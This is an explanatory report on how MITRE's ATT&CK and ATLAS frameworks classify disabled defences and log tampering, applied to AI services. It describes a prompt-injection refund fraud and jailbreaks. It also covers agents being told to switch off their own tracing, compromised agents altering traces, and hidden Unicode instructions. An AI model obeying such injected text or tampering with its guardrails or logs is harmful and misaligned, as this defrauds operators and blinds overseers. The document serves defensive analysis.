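# How adversary-technique frameworks cover disabled defences and log tampering in AI systems

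## What are adversary-technique frameworks, and what do AI services log and defend with?

An adversary-technique framework is a catalogue of what attackers do when they break into computer systems, sorted by purpose and written in a shared vocabulary. Security teams use these catalogues to decide what to defend, write rules that raise alarms, rehearse attacks and compare products. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, also publishes ATLAS, a newer catalogue of attacks on systems built around AI models.

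Some ATT&CK entries cover attacks on the defences themselves, such as switching off a security tool or wiping a log that would have exposed the attacker. These entries are disproportionately important because detecting the other techniques depends on working tools and intact logs. A team with a good alarm for every other technique still detects nothing if the intruder first cuts off the data that feeds the alarms.

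### Where ATT&CK and ATLAS came from

ATT&CK grew out of FMX, a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 on part of its own corporate network. One team imitated known attackers there, and another tried to catch them from the data that the machines produced. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) write in *MITRE ATT&CK* that the attacking team needed a list of attacker behaviour to script its exercises, and the defending team needed the same list to measure its progress. MITRE drew up the first version in September 2013, mainly for Windows networks, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques. The current release, v20, dates from 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part for company networks and cloud services. Separate parts cover mobile devices and industrial control systems. In February 2026, MITRE announced an independent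 advisory council to support the programme's long-term upkeep (MITRE, 2026).

Most of ATT&CK's content comes from public incident reports and threat intelligence, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is a strength because an entry usually describes something real intruders have done, but an attack that nobody has reported publicly may well have no entry. Strom and colleagues write that ATT&CK concentrates on external adversaries who compromise a network and operate inside it. Both limits matter for AI services because their incident history is short and the party that interferes with a log could be an agent that the operator itself deployed.

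ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the matrix as a joint release with MITRE, with contributions from IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and others. HiddenLayer dates the name ATLAS to June 2021. The framework is meant to show security analysts and AI developers which attacks on AI systems are realistic. MITRE (2023) describes it as a complement to ATT&CK that accepts a wider range of evidence, including realistic demonstrations by red teams, the groups that organisations employ to attack their own systems. Each technique therefore carries a maturity label, such as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", which helps readers tell a laboratory result from a real attack.

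MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) closely resembles ATT&CK. In release 2026.07, 14 of its 16 tactics point to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, cover getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it. ATLAS also changes faster. ATT&CK has two main releases a year, whereas *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly ones, so a statement that ATLAS lacks an entry can go out of date within weeks. Cunningham and Dotter credit one project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, in a phase of work that emphasized language models and agents.

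### The parts of an entry

Windows, for example, keeps logs of events such as logins and errors. An intruder with administrator rights may delete these logs so that nobody can reconstruct the break-in.

ATT&CK v20 classifies disabling defences and tampering with logs at three levels. The tactic is the attacker's goal, here Defense Impairment (TA0112), which MITRE describes as breaking security mechanisms "so defenders can't see or trust what's happening". The technique is a way of reaching that goal, here Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), which covers interference with antivirus, logging agents, sensors and similar software. The sub-technique narrows the technique to one act on one platform, here Clear Windows Event Logs (T1685.005). A technique can serve several tactics, but a sub-technique has exactly one parent technique.

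The rest of the entry gives evidence and advice. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists more than forty recorded examples for log clearing, which ATT&CK calls procedures: particular groups, campaigns or pieces of software that investigators have tied to the behaviour. They range from NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017, to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that cleared logs selectively. Then come the mitigations, measures that stop the technique from working or blunt its effect. This entry has three:

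- forward events quickly to a separate server, out of the intruder's reach;
- restrict who may touch the log files on the machine;
- encrypt the files, so that an intruder learns less from them.

MITRE reworked detection in ATT&CK v18, as SecurityWeek reported in *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*. A technique now links to a separate page for its "detection strategy", which contains one or more "analytics" that describe what to look for and in which data. For example, MITRE's *Detection of Event Log Clearing on Windows via Behavioral Chain* (2025) describes a sequence in which somebody gains elevated privileges and then clears a log. The analytic draws on the event that Windows writes when somebody clears the Security log, and on records of program starts and file deletions from Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool. Defenders adjust the time window and the list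 of users to suit their network, since administrators sometimes clear logs for innocent reasons.

All three sources the analytic uses are themselves logs, so an attacker can delete them too. The same weakness appears in every AI case. The group APT38, one of the recorded examples, clears both the Windows event logs and the Sysmon logs, which would remove everything the analytic needs if the only copies were on that machine. The detection therefore depends on the first mitigation, because a copy of the evidence has to leave the machine before the attacker gets to it.

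### The layers of an AI service and the records they leave

Most companies that use a large language model rent access from a cloud provider or a model developer and build a service around it. For example, a retailer might build a support assistant that can answer questions, look up orders and pay small refunds.

The retailer's administrators use a cloud account to create, configure and delete everything else. The control-plane log records these actions, including who changed which setting and when. The account contains the model endpoint, the address where the retailer's software sends prompts and receives responses. The model-invocation log records these calls, sometimes with the full text and sometimes with only the time, the account and the amount of text. Guardrails are filters outside the model that check its inputs and outputs. A guardrail decision log records which check ran on a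 given text, what it found and whether it blocked anything.

The assistant is also an agent, meaning that the model's output can trigger actions. A program around the model passes its requests to tools (the order database, the refund system) and returns the results. The agent trace records these requests and results in order. The model also reads from two stores. The conversation history holds the messages between the customer and the assistant, and the document store holds material such as the returns policy. Documents are often kept in a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning. Unlike a log, these stores are read again by the model, so someone who edits a stored conversation changes the evidence and may also change what the assistant does next.

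Monitoring is the last layer. It gathers copies of the other records, searches them and raises alerts. Because it observes little directly, its alerts can be no more reliable than the records it receives.

ATLAS 2026.07 already treats several of these parts as possible targets for an intruder. Its Lateral Movement tactic, which covers moving from one compromised system to the next, mentions vector databases and agents. It includes agents because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

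The records differ a good deal in who controls them. The table gives the usual arrangement; individual products vary.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can change it | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-plane log | The cloud provider | Customers generally cannot edit the provider's own entries, but an administrator can stop, redirect or delete the copies exported for long-term storage | Who switched off a safeguard, changed a permission or deleted a resource |
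| Model-invocation log | The provider's endpoint, or a gateway that the customer puts in front of it; often only after the customer turns logging on | Anyone with rights over the logging setting or over the storage behind it | What the model received and returned, and which account made the call |
| Guardrail decision log | The filter, whether the provider or the customer runs it | Whoever configures the filter or holds its storage | Whether a check ran at all, and what it let through |
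| Agent trace | The software that runs the agent, usually the customer's | Developers and administrators, and the agent too if its tools reach the place where the trace is stored | The order of the tool calls and the input that led to each one |
| Conversation history | The customer's application | The application, its administrators and often the user, who can delete a chat | What the user wrote and saw, and any text planted in one session that took effect in a later one |

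Suppose that the retailer's assistant pays a string of refunds to a fraudster who hid instructions for the model in an attached complaint letter, an attack usually called prompt injection. The conversation history shows only a complaint and a courteous reply. The agent trace shows that the assistant opened the attachment and then called the refund tool eleven times. The invocation log, if it keeps full text, contains the hidden instructions as the model received them. The guardrail log shows that the filter checked the typed message but not the attachment. The control-plane log may show whether the retailer had always configured the filter that way or somebody narrowed its scope a week earlier. The investigator needs that record to tell an oversight from sabotage.

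The trace is the most exposed of these records. A cloud provider writes the control-plane log on its own systems, where the customer's administrators have less access. Software running beside the agent writes the trace, sometimes on the same machine and under the same account, so a compromised agent may have the permissions needed to alter it. The trace is also the best record of what an agent did. ATT&CK's closest entry, Disable or Modify Cloud Log (T1685.002 in v19), covers "audit and application logs" in general terms, and it is debatable whether that includes traces or guardrail logs.

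### Evasion, impairment and log tampering

People often say that an attacker "bypassed" a safeguard, and the word hides a difference that matters for the response.

An attacker evades a defence by getting past it while it works as its owner intended, for example by wording a hidden instruction so that a filter scores it as harmless. An attacker impairs a defence by changing the defence itself. Someone with administrator rights might turn the filter off or exempt attachments from it, which also helps every other attacker. In log tampering, the attacker targets the record of activity by deleting logs, stopping logging, sending the logs elsewhere or filling them with false entries, and the filter may keep working perfectly throughout.

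In April 2026, MITRE separated evasion from impairment at the tactic level in ATT&CK v19 by splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month lists the split among the biggest changes in the release. Under MITRE's definition, an attacker using Stealth hides "without modifying security controls or compromising collection and monitoring feeds". Log tampering falls largely under Defense Impairment rather than a tactic of its own, which is consistent with MITRE's treatment of logging as a defence.

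VERIS, a scheme for describing past security incidents, lists "Disable controls" as a kind of attacker action and "Log tampering" as a kind of damage to data. The mapping in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1685.005 Clear Windows Event Logs* links both to the single ATT&CK entry on clearing Windows logs. Neither scheme is wrong, but counts of log-tampering incidents will differ between VERIS and ATT&CK.

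Distinguishing evasion, impairment and tampering matters for AI services because the remedies have little in common. A better classifier helps against evasion but does nothing about an attacker who has stolen an administrator's password. Defending against impairment requires tight permissions and an alert whenever a setting changes. The best protection against tampering is a copy of the logs that the attacker cannot reach.

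ATT&CK also has separate sub-techniques on Windows for disabling event logging, which prevents later events from being recorded, and for clearing logs, which removes the record of earlier ones. MITRE does not always keep the two separate. Its entry for disabling Windows event logging lists the Sandworm Team, which switched off logging during the 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The entry also lists the HomeLand Justice campaign, in which, according to MITRE's description, the attackers deleted logs.

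A single attack can also evade one defence in order to impair another. For example, the hidden instruction could get past the filter and then tell the agent to turn off its own tracing. An analyst who files the incident only under prompt injection will miss the impaired defence.

### Two meanings of coverage

"Coverage" can mean two things here. Framework coverage means that a catalogue has an entry describing a given attack, while detection coverage means that a particular defender has a working way of noticing it. A team can have either one without the other. For example, ATT&CK describes the disabling of cloud logs, but a retailer that has set no alert for it still lacks detection coverage. The same retailer could use the control-plane log to raise an alert whenever anybody changes a guardrail setting, even if no catalogue described the attack.

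The confusion usually arises from how teams chart their coverage. Many colour a technique green on the ATT&CK matrix when they consider it covered, often because one detection rule carries its tag. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, points out that two organisations can show the same green square but have very different capabilities. She proposes first counting a technique's "implementations", the behaviourally distinct ways of carrying it out. If a technique has eight implementations and a team's rules can observe two, its coverage is 2/8. She also proposes measuring signal quality, meaning how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid and how well it separates an attack from normal work. For example, an attacker can evade a rule that looks for one file name by renaming the file.

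MITRE's own staff had warned against treating the matrix as a checklist well before this. Strom and colleagues call coverage of every technique unrealistic and note that not every technique should raise an alarm. For example, intruders run the command that displays a computer's network settings, but administrators run it all the time too. Alerting on each use would overwhelm analysts, so recording it may be enough. The same argument applies to agents, which make so many legitimate tool calls that an alert on each one would be useless. Tampering with the trace then becomes more serious, because a team that records calls without alerting on them has no alerts to fall back on if the record is altered.

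The tags can also hide existing coverage. Splunk's *Detection* page for cleared Windows logs describes a rule based on the event Windows writes when somebody clears the Security log. The page has listed the rule under T1070.001 and Defense Evasion, the identifier and tactic used before April 2026. A team that draws its chart from v20 identifiers would find no match and mark the technique as a gap, even though its library already has a usable rule.

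## How does MITRE's general framework describe disabling defences and tampering with logs?

In ATT&CK v20, the main entry for disabling defences and tampering with logs is Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), under the Defense Impairment tactic (TA0112). Both were added in April 2026. Before then, ATT&CK split the same behaviour between two techniques in a much larger tactic, Defense Evasion. Many detection rules and incident reports still use the old numbers, so readers need both sets.

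### Why MITRE split Defense Evasion

MITRE used to define Defense Evasion as whatever adversaries do to avoid detection throughout a compromise. Its examples included both evasion, such as encrypting scripts, and impairment of defences, such as uninstalling security software.

*MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, a guide from the security automation vendor D3 Security, explains why the difference matters to people who handle alerts. A Stealth alert calls for hunting, in which analysts gather related events and try to confirm that someone meant harm. A Defense Impairment alert calls for immediate containment and a check on whether the affected control still works. D3 Security adds that often the only sign of a disabled tool is that it stops sending signals. Most security teams respond to signals they receive, and few have built alerts for signals that stop.

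MITRE had divided a tactic for similar reasons before. The original Windows version of ATT&CK had no Collection tactic, and Exfiltration covered gathering data and taking it out of the network. Strom and colleagues explain that MITRE separated the two because the attacker's motives differed, the acts happened at different times and defenders could detect them in different places. Hiding from security tools and disabling them differ in much the same ways. For example, hidden malware leaves traces in tools that still run, while a stopped tool leaves a gap in the data and possibly a record of who stopped it.

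When MITRE previewed the change at ATT&CKCon 6.0, it still called the second tactic Impair Defenses, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*. Some preparation guides from that period therefore use that name, although no release ever used it for a tactic.

MITRE separates Stealth from Defense Impairment by attacker intent, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), a summary by a Russian security company. Intent is an awkward criterion because logs don't record it. MITRE writes that adversaries clear Windows event logs "to hide the activity of an intrusion", which sounds like Stealth, yet it files the act under Defense Impairment. Under MITRE's definition, Stealth leaves security controls and data collection unmodified, so a more practical test is whether the attacker changed the security tool, its settings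 or its records. This test doesn't settle every case, and MITRE lists some techniques under both tactics.

In v19.0, Defense Impairment had 18 techniques and 38 sub-techniques. Six of the techniques have new numbers, T1685 to T1690. The other twelve kept older numbers and cover much more than alarms and logs, including changing how a system checks passwords, weakening the encryption on a network device and altering a company's cloud computing setup. MITRE seems to have moved some of these before updating their descriptions. For example, the v19.0 description of Modify Cloud Resource Hierarchy (T1666) still gives the attacker's purpose as evading defences.

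### From the old identifiers to the new ones

MITRE published a crosswalk, a file that matches each old identifier to its replacement. The largest change is to Impair Defenses (T1562), the old parent technique. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's detection software, says that MITRE merged T1562 and two of its sub-techniques into T1685 and renumbered the other sub-techniques. D3 Security reports that T1562.004 moved to T1686. Most of the other rows below pair entries with matching names and subjects.

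| Before v19 | Since v19 |
|---|---|
| T1562 Impair Defenses, T1562.001 Disable or Modify Tools, T1562.006 Indicator Blocking | T1685 Disable or Modify Tools |
| T1562.002 Disable Windows Event Logging | T1685.001 Disable or Modify Windows Event Log |
| T1562.008 Disable or Modify Cloud Logs | T1685.002 Disable or Modify Cloud Log |
| T1562.011 Spoof Security Alerting | T1685.003 Modify or Spoof Tool UI |
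| T1562.012 Disable or Modify Linux Audit System | T1685.004 Disable or Modify Linux Audit System Log |
| T1070.001 Clear Windows Event Logs | T1685.005 Clear Windows Event Logs |
| T1070.002 Clear Linux or Mac System Logs | T1685.006 Clear Linux or Mac System Logs |
| T1562.004 Disable or Modify System Firewall | T1686 Disable or Modify System Firewall |
| T1562.007 Disable or Modify Cloud Firewall | T1686.001 Cloud Firewall |
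| T1562.009 Safe Mode Boot | T1688 Safe Mode Boot |
| T1562.010 Downgrade Attack | T1689 Downgrade Attack |
| T1562.003 Impair Command History Logging | T1690 Prevent Command History Logging |

MITRE used to list log clearing under Indicator Removal (T1070), alongside deleting malware files and other ways of cleaning up, but now groups it with switching the log off. A single technique therefore covers attacks on a log before, during and after the events the log should have recorded.

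MITRE renamed T1211 from Exploitation for Defense Evasion to Exploitation for Stealth, and added T1687, Exploitation for Defense Impairment, for attackers who exploit a flaw to break a defence. A rule with the old T1211 tag could belong under either technique or both, so each rule needs its own decision. MITRE moved a few other techniques out of this area to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation.

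MITRE gave Stealth the number TA0005, which used to mean Defense Evasion. Elastic warns that each alert in its software stores its own copy of the mapping, so remapping a rule changes only later alerts. A search for TA0005 then returns old Defense Evasion alerts and new Stealth alerts, but misses new alerts for Defense Impairment (TA0112). A drop in TA0005 alerts after April 2026 may therefore reflect only the relabelling. To compare the months before and after the change, a security team has to search for both numbers.

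### T1685 and its six sub-techniques

The parent entry describes attacks at several points between an event on a machine and the analyst who should see it. An intruder can stop a security tool, delete its configuration or prevent it from updating, or can leave the tool running and interfere with the data it depends on. MITRE mentions redirecting the Windows Security log and disrupting the pipelines that forward events to a central system. It also lists attacks on cloud monitoring agents, the small programs that report on a rented server.

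The v20 entry has about 130 recorded examples. A large share of them concern malware that kills antivirus programs on Windows, but some are closer to the subject of log tampering:

- Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, disabled logging and also stopped devices from sending their logs to the servers that collect them.
- JumbledPath, a piece of malware, can impair logging on every device along its route to a compromised machine.
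- TeamTNT, a criminal group that attacks cloud servers, uninstalled the monitoring agents of Alibaba and Tencent.
- Raspberry Robin, another piece of malware, can exempt a computer's entire main drive from antivirus scans. The antivirus program keeps running and has almost nothing left to scan.

In the Contagious Interview campaign, attackers persuaded victims to turn off the container that isolated untrusted code from the rest of the computer. MITRE records this under T1685, so the entry doesn't require the attacker to disable the defence personally.

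The mitigations include checking that every machine meant to have a monitoring agent is still reporting to the central console, and looking for unapproved exemptions. MITRE also suggests restarting log forwarding automatically at intervals. The detection strategy, DET0497, has seven analytics, roughly one per platform. Several look for a suspicious act followed by a gap in the data. On Linux, for example, the pattern includes logs that stop abruptly after someone uses a privileged command line.

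Five of the six sub-techniques concern logs:

- **T1685.001, Disable or Modify Windows Event Log.** The intruder stops the logging service or changes the policy that determines which events Windows records. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, which reproduces MITRE's new texts, the target may be the whole system or a single application. One route to disabling the Security log doesn't even need administrator rights.
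- **T1685.002, Disable or Modify Cloud Log.** The intruder limits what a cloud service records.
- **T1685.003, Modify or Spoof Tool UI.** The intruder fakes the display of a security tool so that it appears healthy. MITRE's example is a false Windows Security window that reports the computer as protected after somebody has disabled the real program.
- **T1685.004, Disable or Modify Linux Audit System Log.** The target is the Linux component that records processes, logins, file access and network activity according to rules set by the administrator.
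- **T1685.005, Clear Windows Event Logs.** The intruder deletes records that already exist.
- **T1685.006, Clear Linux or Mac System Logs.** This is the same act on Linux and macOS, where most system logs sit in one directory.

None of the six specifically covers writing false entries into a log. The parent entry mentions manipulating the data that detection relies on, which is probably close enough for an analyst who needs a label. Another candidate is Stored Data Manipulation, which Strom and colleagues place under the Impact tactic and illustrate with an attacker who changes a bank balance in a database. An altered log is also stored data, but that entry is about damage to the victim's information, and a team that searches only Defense Impairment would not find it.

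### T1686 to T1690

T1686 covers firewalls, which control traffic between networks and machines. Its sub-techniques cover cloud firewalls, network device firewalls and the built-in Windows firewall. The Windows sub-technique (T1686.003) was new in v19.

T1687 covers exploiting a vulnerability in the security software itself. It differs from T1685 in the method used. An intruder with administrator rights can often just switch a tool off, but one who lacks them may look for a bug in it. T1688 is narrower. It covers attackers who force Windows to restart in safe mode, a reduced mode meant for repairs, so that they can use the computer while some security programs aren't running.

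In a downgrade attack (T1689), the intruder makes a system use an older version of a feature that lacks current protections, so there is no need to disable them. In T1690, the intruder stops the command line from saving a history of what is typed, and so can work without leaving that record of their commands.

### Disable or Modify Cloud Log in detail

T1685.002 is especially relevant to AI services because they mostly run in the cloud. The v19 entry, which MITRE last edited on 12 May 2026, defines the technique as disabling or modifying cloud logging "to limit what data is collected". The attacker needs enough permissions to change the settings, and MITRE assumes an intruder may have them. The entry covers infrastructure as a service (rented servers and storage), identity providers (which handle logins), office suites and software as a service. Of these four platforms, the parent entry in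 v20 lists only infrastructure as a service, so a team that filters ATT&CK by platform could see the sub-technique without its parent.

MITRE's examples for Amazon Web Services (AWS) range from obvious to subtle. The obvious one is disabling CloudTrail, the service that records administrative actions, or its connection to the CloudWatch monitoring service. An intruder can also turn off logging for other regions and then work in one of them. Removing a notification topic leaves the log complete but stops messages from reaching the people or programs waiting for them. Turning off log-file validation also deletes no records, but it removes the means of proving later that nobody altered the files.

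The examples for Microsoft's office suite include exempting a user's mailbox from auditing, switching off advanced auditing for that user, and downgrading the user's licence from the E5 tier to E3, which has fewer auditing features. The downgrade is hard to catch with a rule that monitors logging settings because the intruder changes a subscription instead, and an administrator might make the same change to save money.

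The v19 entry has only two recorded examples. APT29, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence, disabled Microsoft's Purview Audit on targeted accounts and then stole their email, so the record available to investigators ends just before the theft. The second example is Pacu, a tool for testing the security of AWS accounts, which can disable or restrict several logging services. Pacu's listing shows that the attack is possible and has been automated, which is weaker evidence than an intrusion.

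The v19 cloud entry lists one mitigation, User Account Management, which recommends that organisations turn logging on by default and let only those who need it change the logging policy. This helps against a stolen ordinary account but does much less against a stolen administrator account, which is the case the definition addresses. The entry for clearing Windows logs recommends forwarding events to a separate server, but the cloud entry has no equivalent recommendation.

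DET0289, the detection strategy, contains four analytics, which line up with the four platforms.

| Analytic | Where it applies | What the defender looks for |
|---|---|---|
| AN0801 | Infrastructure as a service | Commands that stop, delete or redirect a log, together with activity by a privileged user |
| AN0802 | Identity provider | Changes to policy or configuration that remove logging for critical accounts |
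| AN0803 | Office suite | A mailbox exemption or licence downgrade, and a sudden absence of mailbox records for a monitored user |
| AN0804 | Software as a service | Changes in an administration panel that stop event exports or logging integrations |

Most of this depends on the control-plane log, which records administrative actions, including the command that stops a log. AN0801 is probably the easiest to apply, since the commands have fixed names and few people should be running them. AN0803 is harder because a defender has to know how much activity a mailbox normally produces to notice that it has gone quiet. A mailbox can also go quiet because its owner is on holiday.

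T1685.002 focuses on which logs a cloud service will collect in future. Windows has separate sub-techniques for stopping a log and clearing it, but the cloud has only this one, and none of MITRE's examples involves deleting stored records. An analyst could reasonably stretch the entry to cover such deletion, but its mitigation and analytics would fit poorly, because emptying a storage location requires different permissions and leaves different traces from changing a logging policy.

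### Log-related behaviour that remains under Stealth

The v19.0 list of Defense Impairment techniques doesn't include Indicator Removal (T1070), which log clearing used to belong to. Indicator Removal's remaining sub-techniques include clearing command history, clearing mailbox data, deleting files and altering file timestamps. These fit Stealth because they remove traces but leave the defences running.

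MITRE puts preventing the command line from recording its history under T1690 and Defense Impairment, while deleting the history afterwards remains under T1070 and Stealth. For Windows event logs, MITRE puts both acts under T1685. This may be because an event log exists for monitoring, while a command history, in MITRE's description, exists so that users can retrace what they have done. The same uncertainty about classification arises with any record that people keep for convenience and investigators later use as evidence.

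Deleting a file can be even harder to classify. Strom and colleagues classify it by purpose, so deleting files to avoid detection belongs under File Deletion, and deleting them to do damage belongs under Data Destruction, in the Impact tactic. If the file is an exported log, T1685 is a third possibility. Two competent analysts could label the same deletion differently, so anyone counting log-tampering incidents should search all three techniques.

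Other Stealth techniques leave the log complete but misleading. In masquerading (T1036), for example, an intruder gives a malicious program the name of a legitimate one. The log correctly records that a program with that name ran, and the analyst wrongly concludes that it was the legitimate program.

### What counts as evidence for an entry

MITRE usually sums up ATT&CK as a record of real attacks, and in February 2026 MITRE again described it as "grounded in real-world observations". The working rule is looser than this. Strom and colleagues, in the 2020 revision of their paper, distinguish four kinds of evidence:

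- **Reported:** public sources describe the behaviour in real attacks.
- **Reported, non-public:** the evidence of use is private, but public sources show that the technique exists.
- **Underreported:** attackers are probably using the technique, but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to share.
- **Unreported:** no source, public or private, records any use. This can include new research that red teams have published.

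For the last two, MITRE uses its discretion, considering how credible the source is, how useful the technique would be to an attacker and how likely attackers are to adopt it. So an attack can be included in ATT&CK without a public incident. Strom and colleagues reasonably justify this flexibility by pointing out that organisations never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. They add that attackers have adopted techniques that researchers published first.

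The framework still leans strongly towards what people have already reported. T1685 has about 130 examples and its cloud sub-technique has two, a gap that probably reflects where investigators have been looking more than what attackers prefer. Researchers have publicly analysed Windows malware for decades. Intrusions into cloud accounts have a shorter history, and often only the customer and the provider can see the evidence.

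MITRE has had this problem with other platforms. Strom and colleagues write that far fewer reports described persistent threat groups attacking Linux and Mac systems than attacking Windows. MITRE therefore accepted evidence from other real attacks when the technique resembled what such groups usually do. It could do the same for a newer technology, but someone would still have to notice an attack and describe it.

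The rule also affects how MITRE adds new behaviour to ATT&CK. MITRE can create a technique, add a sub-technique or widen the text of an existing entry, and it chooses by comparing factors such as the attacker's objective, the actions involved, the means of detection and the available mitigations. If attacks differ only in the product they target, MITRE may well just add a sentence to an existing entry. The lack of a dedicated technique number for attacks on a new kind of safeguard is therefore weak evidence that ATT&CK excludes them, but it does mean that defenders get no examples or detection advice written for that safeguard.

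The argument for the rule is that it keeps the catalogue usable. A list of everything that could go wrong would be endless, and defenders would spend money on attacks that nobody carries out. The drawback is that attacks are added late. This hurts most the organisations that adopt a technology first, because their incidents are the ones that later justify the entry.

### The AI-related techniques in v19 and v20

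V19 added two techniques involving AI. Query Public AI Services (T1682) covers attackers who ask a public chatbot or similar service about a target, for example to learn who works there or which technologies it uses. Its purpose matches the Reconnaissance tactic. Generate Content (T1683) covers producing material for scams, false identities and influence campaigns, with one sub-technique for written content and one for audio-visual content. Its purpose matches Resource Development, the tactic for preparing what an attack will need.

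In both techniques, AI is the attacker's tool. T1683 doesn't require AI, since it also covers content that people write themselves or buy from others. Positive Technologies and D3 Security both say that MITRE generally catalogues the behaviour, whatever tool the attacker uses. Neither technique appears in the v19.0 list for Defense Impairment.

T1682 also gives some idea of the delay between reports of a behaviour and its addition to ATT&CK. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces the two reports that MITRE cites for the technique. The older one, from Microsoft, dates from February 2024, 26 months before the technique appeared. ATT&CK already had an entry for obtaining access to AI tools, but no separate entry for this particular behaviour.

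AI is a target in another entry new in v19, which covers hiding malicious content with invisible Unicode characters that a computer processes but doesn't display. MITRE mentions that attackers have used them to hide instructions for AI systems in emails and documents that look harmless to a person. This is concealment, since the filter and the log keep working, and the entry isn't in the Defense Impairment list. Elastic places another new v19 technique, Social Engineering (T1684), under Stealth. In that technique, attackers use AI to deceive people, for instance with a synthetic voice on the telephone.

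The cases follow the same pattern. V19 added a campaign in which, according to D3 Security, a group probably directed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out most of an espionage operation. It also added LAMEHUG, malware that queries a language model while it runs. V20 added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, which appears to be the intrusion covered in *AI in the Breach* by the industrial-security company Dragos. *AI in the Breach* describes an attacker who used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026.

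ATT&CK's older vocabulary covers such attackers fairly well. An intruder who gets help from a model still has to steal passwords and move between machines, and ATT&CK has described those acts for years. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, mapped the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for misuse onto ATT&CK and found uses of AI in all 14 tactics the framework had before the split. However, techniques in which AI is only the tool do not describe attacks on a model's own safeguards.

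V20 may have gone further. In its release notes summary, MITRE announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for the Enterprise part, which covers company networks and cloud services. "AI-enabled" suggests AI as a tool, and "AI-focused" could mean that some entries treat it as the target. The summary does not name the techniques or their tactics, so it is unclear whether any of them falls under Defense Impairment. Compared with MITRE's figures for v19, Enterprise grew by a net five techniques and four sub-techniques, though not all of these necessarily concern AI. The text of T1685, which MITRE last edited on 11 September 2026, mentions antivirus programs, sensors, logging agents and cloud monitoring, but no AI models, guardrails or agent traces.

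## What does ATLAS, MITRE's framework for AI systems, say about defeating defences?

ATLAS has one tactic for defeating defences, Defense Evasion (AML.TA0007), which keeps the name that ATT&CK dropped in April 2026. In the data file for release 2026.07, MITRE (2026) describes the attacker's goal as avoiding detection "by AI-enabled security software". Most of the tactic's techniques are ways of hiding. One technique covers switching off an AI agent's safety settings, and another covers editing a chat history. No technique in the release covers stopping, redirecting or deleting an AI service's logs.

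### What the definition includes and leaves out

ATLAS first defines Defense Evasion narrowly, as getting past security software that uses AI. It then broadens the definition to anything attackers do to avoid detection "throughout their compromise", which is how ATT&CK used to define its own tactic of the same name. The only example ATLAS gives is evading AI-enabled security software such as malware detectors.

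On the narrow reading, the defence is itself an AI model. For example, a security company trains a model to recognise malicious files, and an attacker alters a file until the model accepts it. The older ATLAS case studies suggest why MITRE began with this reading. Of the first eighteen (AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0017), five describe researchers getting past models that detect malware, malicious network traffic or unwanted email. In one, researchers at Skylight Cyber got a malicious file past the security company Cylance's AI detector by adding a string of text to it. Three more describe people fooling face recognition, including a man who wore wigs to match forged driving licences and collected at least $3.4 million in false unemployment claims.

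An AI service is different because it is itself what needs defending. Many of its guardrails are classifiers, which may well count as AI-enabled security software, so wording a prompt to get past one fits the definition. Turning the guardrail off, which is impairment, fits less well. ATT&CK's old definition gave uninstalling security software as an example, but MITRE did not carry that example over to ATLAS. The ATLAS definition also doesn't mention logs.

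MITRE last edited the tactic's definition in April 2025. The three entries closest to impairment and log tampering joined ATLAS between September 2025 and January 2026, so the definition describes an earlier and narrower set of techniques. A team that read only the definition would probably conclude that ATLAS does not cover disabled safeguards at all, which slightly understates its coverage.

### Platform and maturity labels

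Each technique has one or more platform labels. "Predictive AI" covers models, such as malware detectors, that classify or score things. "Generative AI" covers models that produce content such as text and images, and "Agentic AI" covers models that can act through tools. "Enterprise" marks techniques that concern the ordinary computer systems, accounts and people around the AI.

The maturity label describes how much evidence there is that a technique works. MITRE added it to the ATLAS data in September 2025, and Cunningham and Dotter report that users can now filter techniques by it. There are three levels:

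- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** broadly, someone has shown it against a realistic system, for example in a red-team exercise.
- **Realized:** broadly, attackers have used it in a real incident.

A low label may be out of date. Release 2026.07 labels Deepfake-Assisted Phishing only Feasible, for example, although MITRE's own references for it include a reported fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Each label also applies to a whole technique, so a Realized technique can include variants that nobody has seen in a real attack. The labels don't measure how much damage an attack would do.

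### The techniques under Defense Evasion

MITRE lists fifteen techniques and one sub-technique numbered AML.T0015 or higher under Defense Evasion. The lower-numbered techniques deal mostly with researching a target, preparing an attack and gaining access. The table groups the fifteen techniques by what the attacker does to the defence. MITRE does not group them this way, and a few could reasonably go in a different group.

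| Technique | What the attacker does | Type | Platforms | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0015 Evade AI Model | Alters data so that a model misjudges it | Evasion | Predictive | Realized |
| AML.T0054 LLM Jailbreak | Gets a language model to ignore its safety rules | Mostly evasion, some impairment | Generative, Agentic | Realized |
| AML.T0067 LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation, with sub-technique Citations (AML.T0067.000) | Makes a model's answer look trustworthy, for example with false citations | Evasion | Generative, Agentic | Demonstrated (both) |
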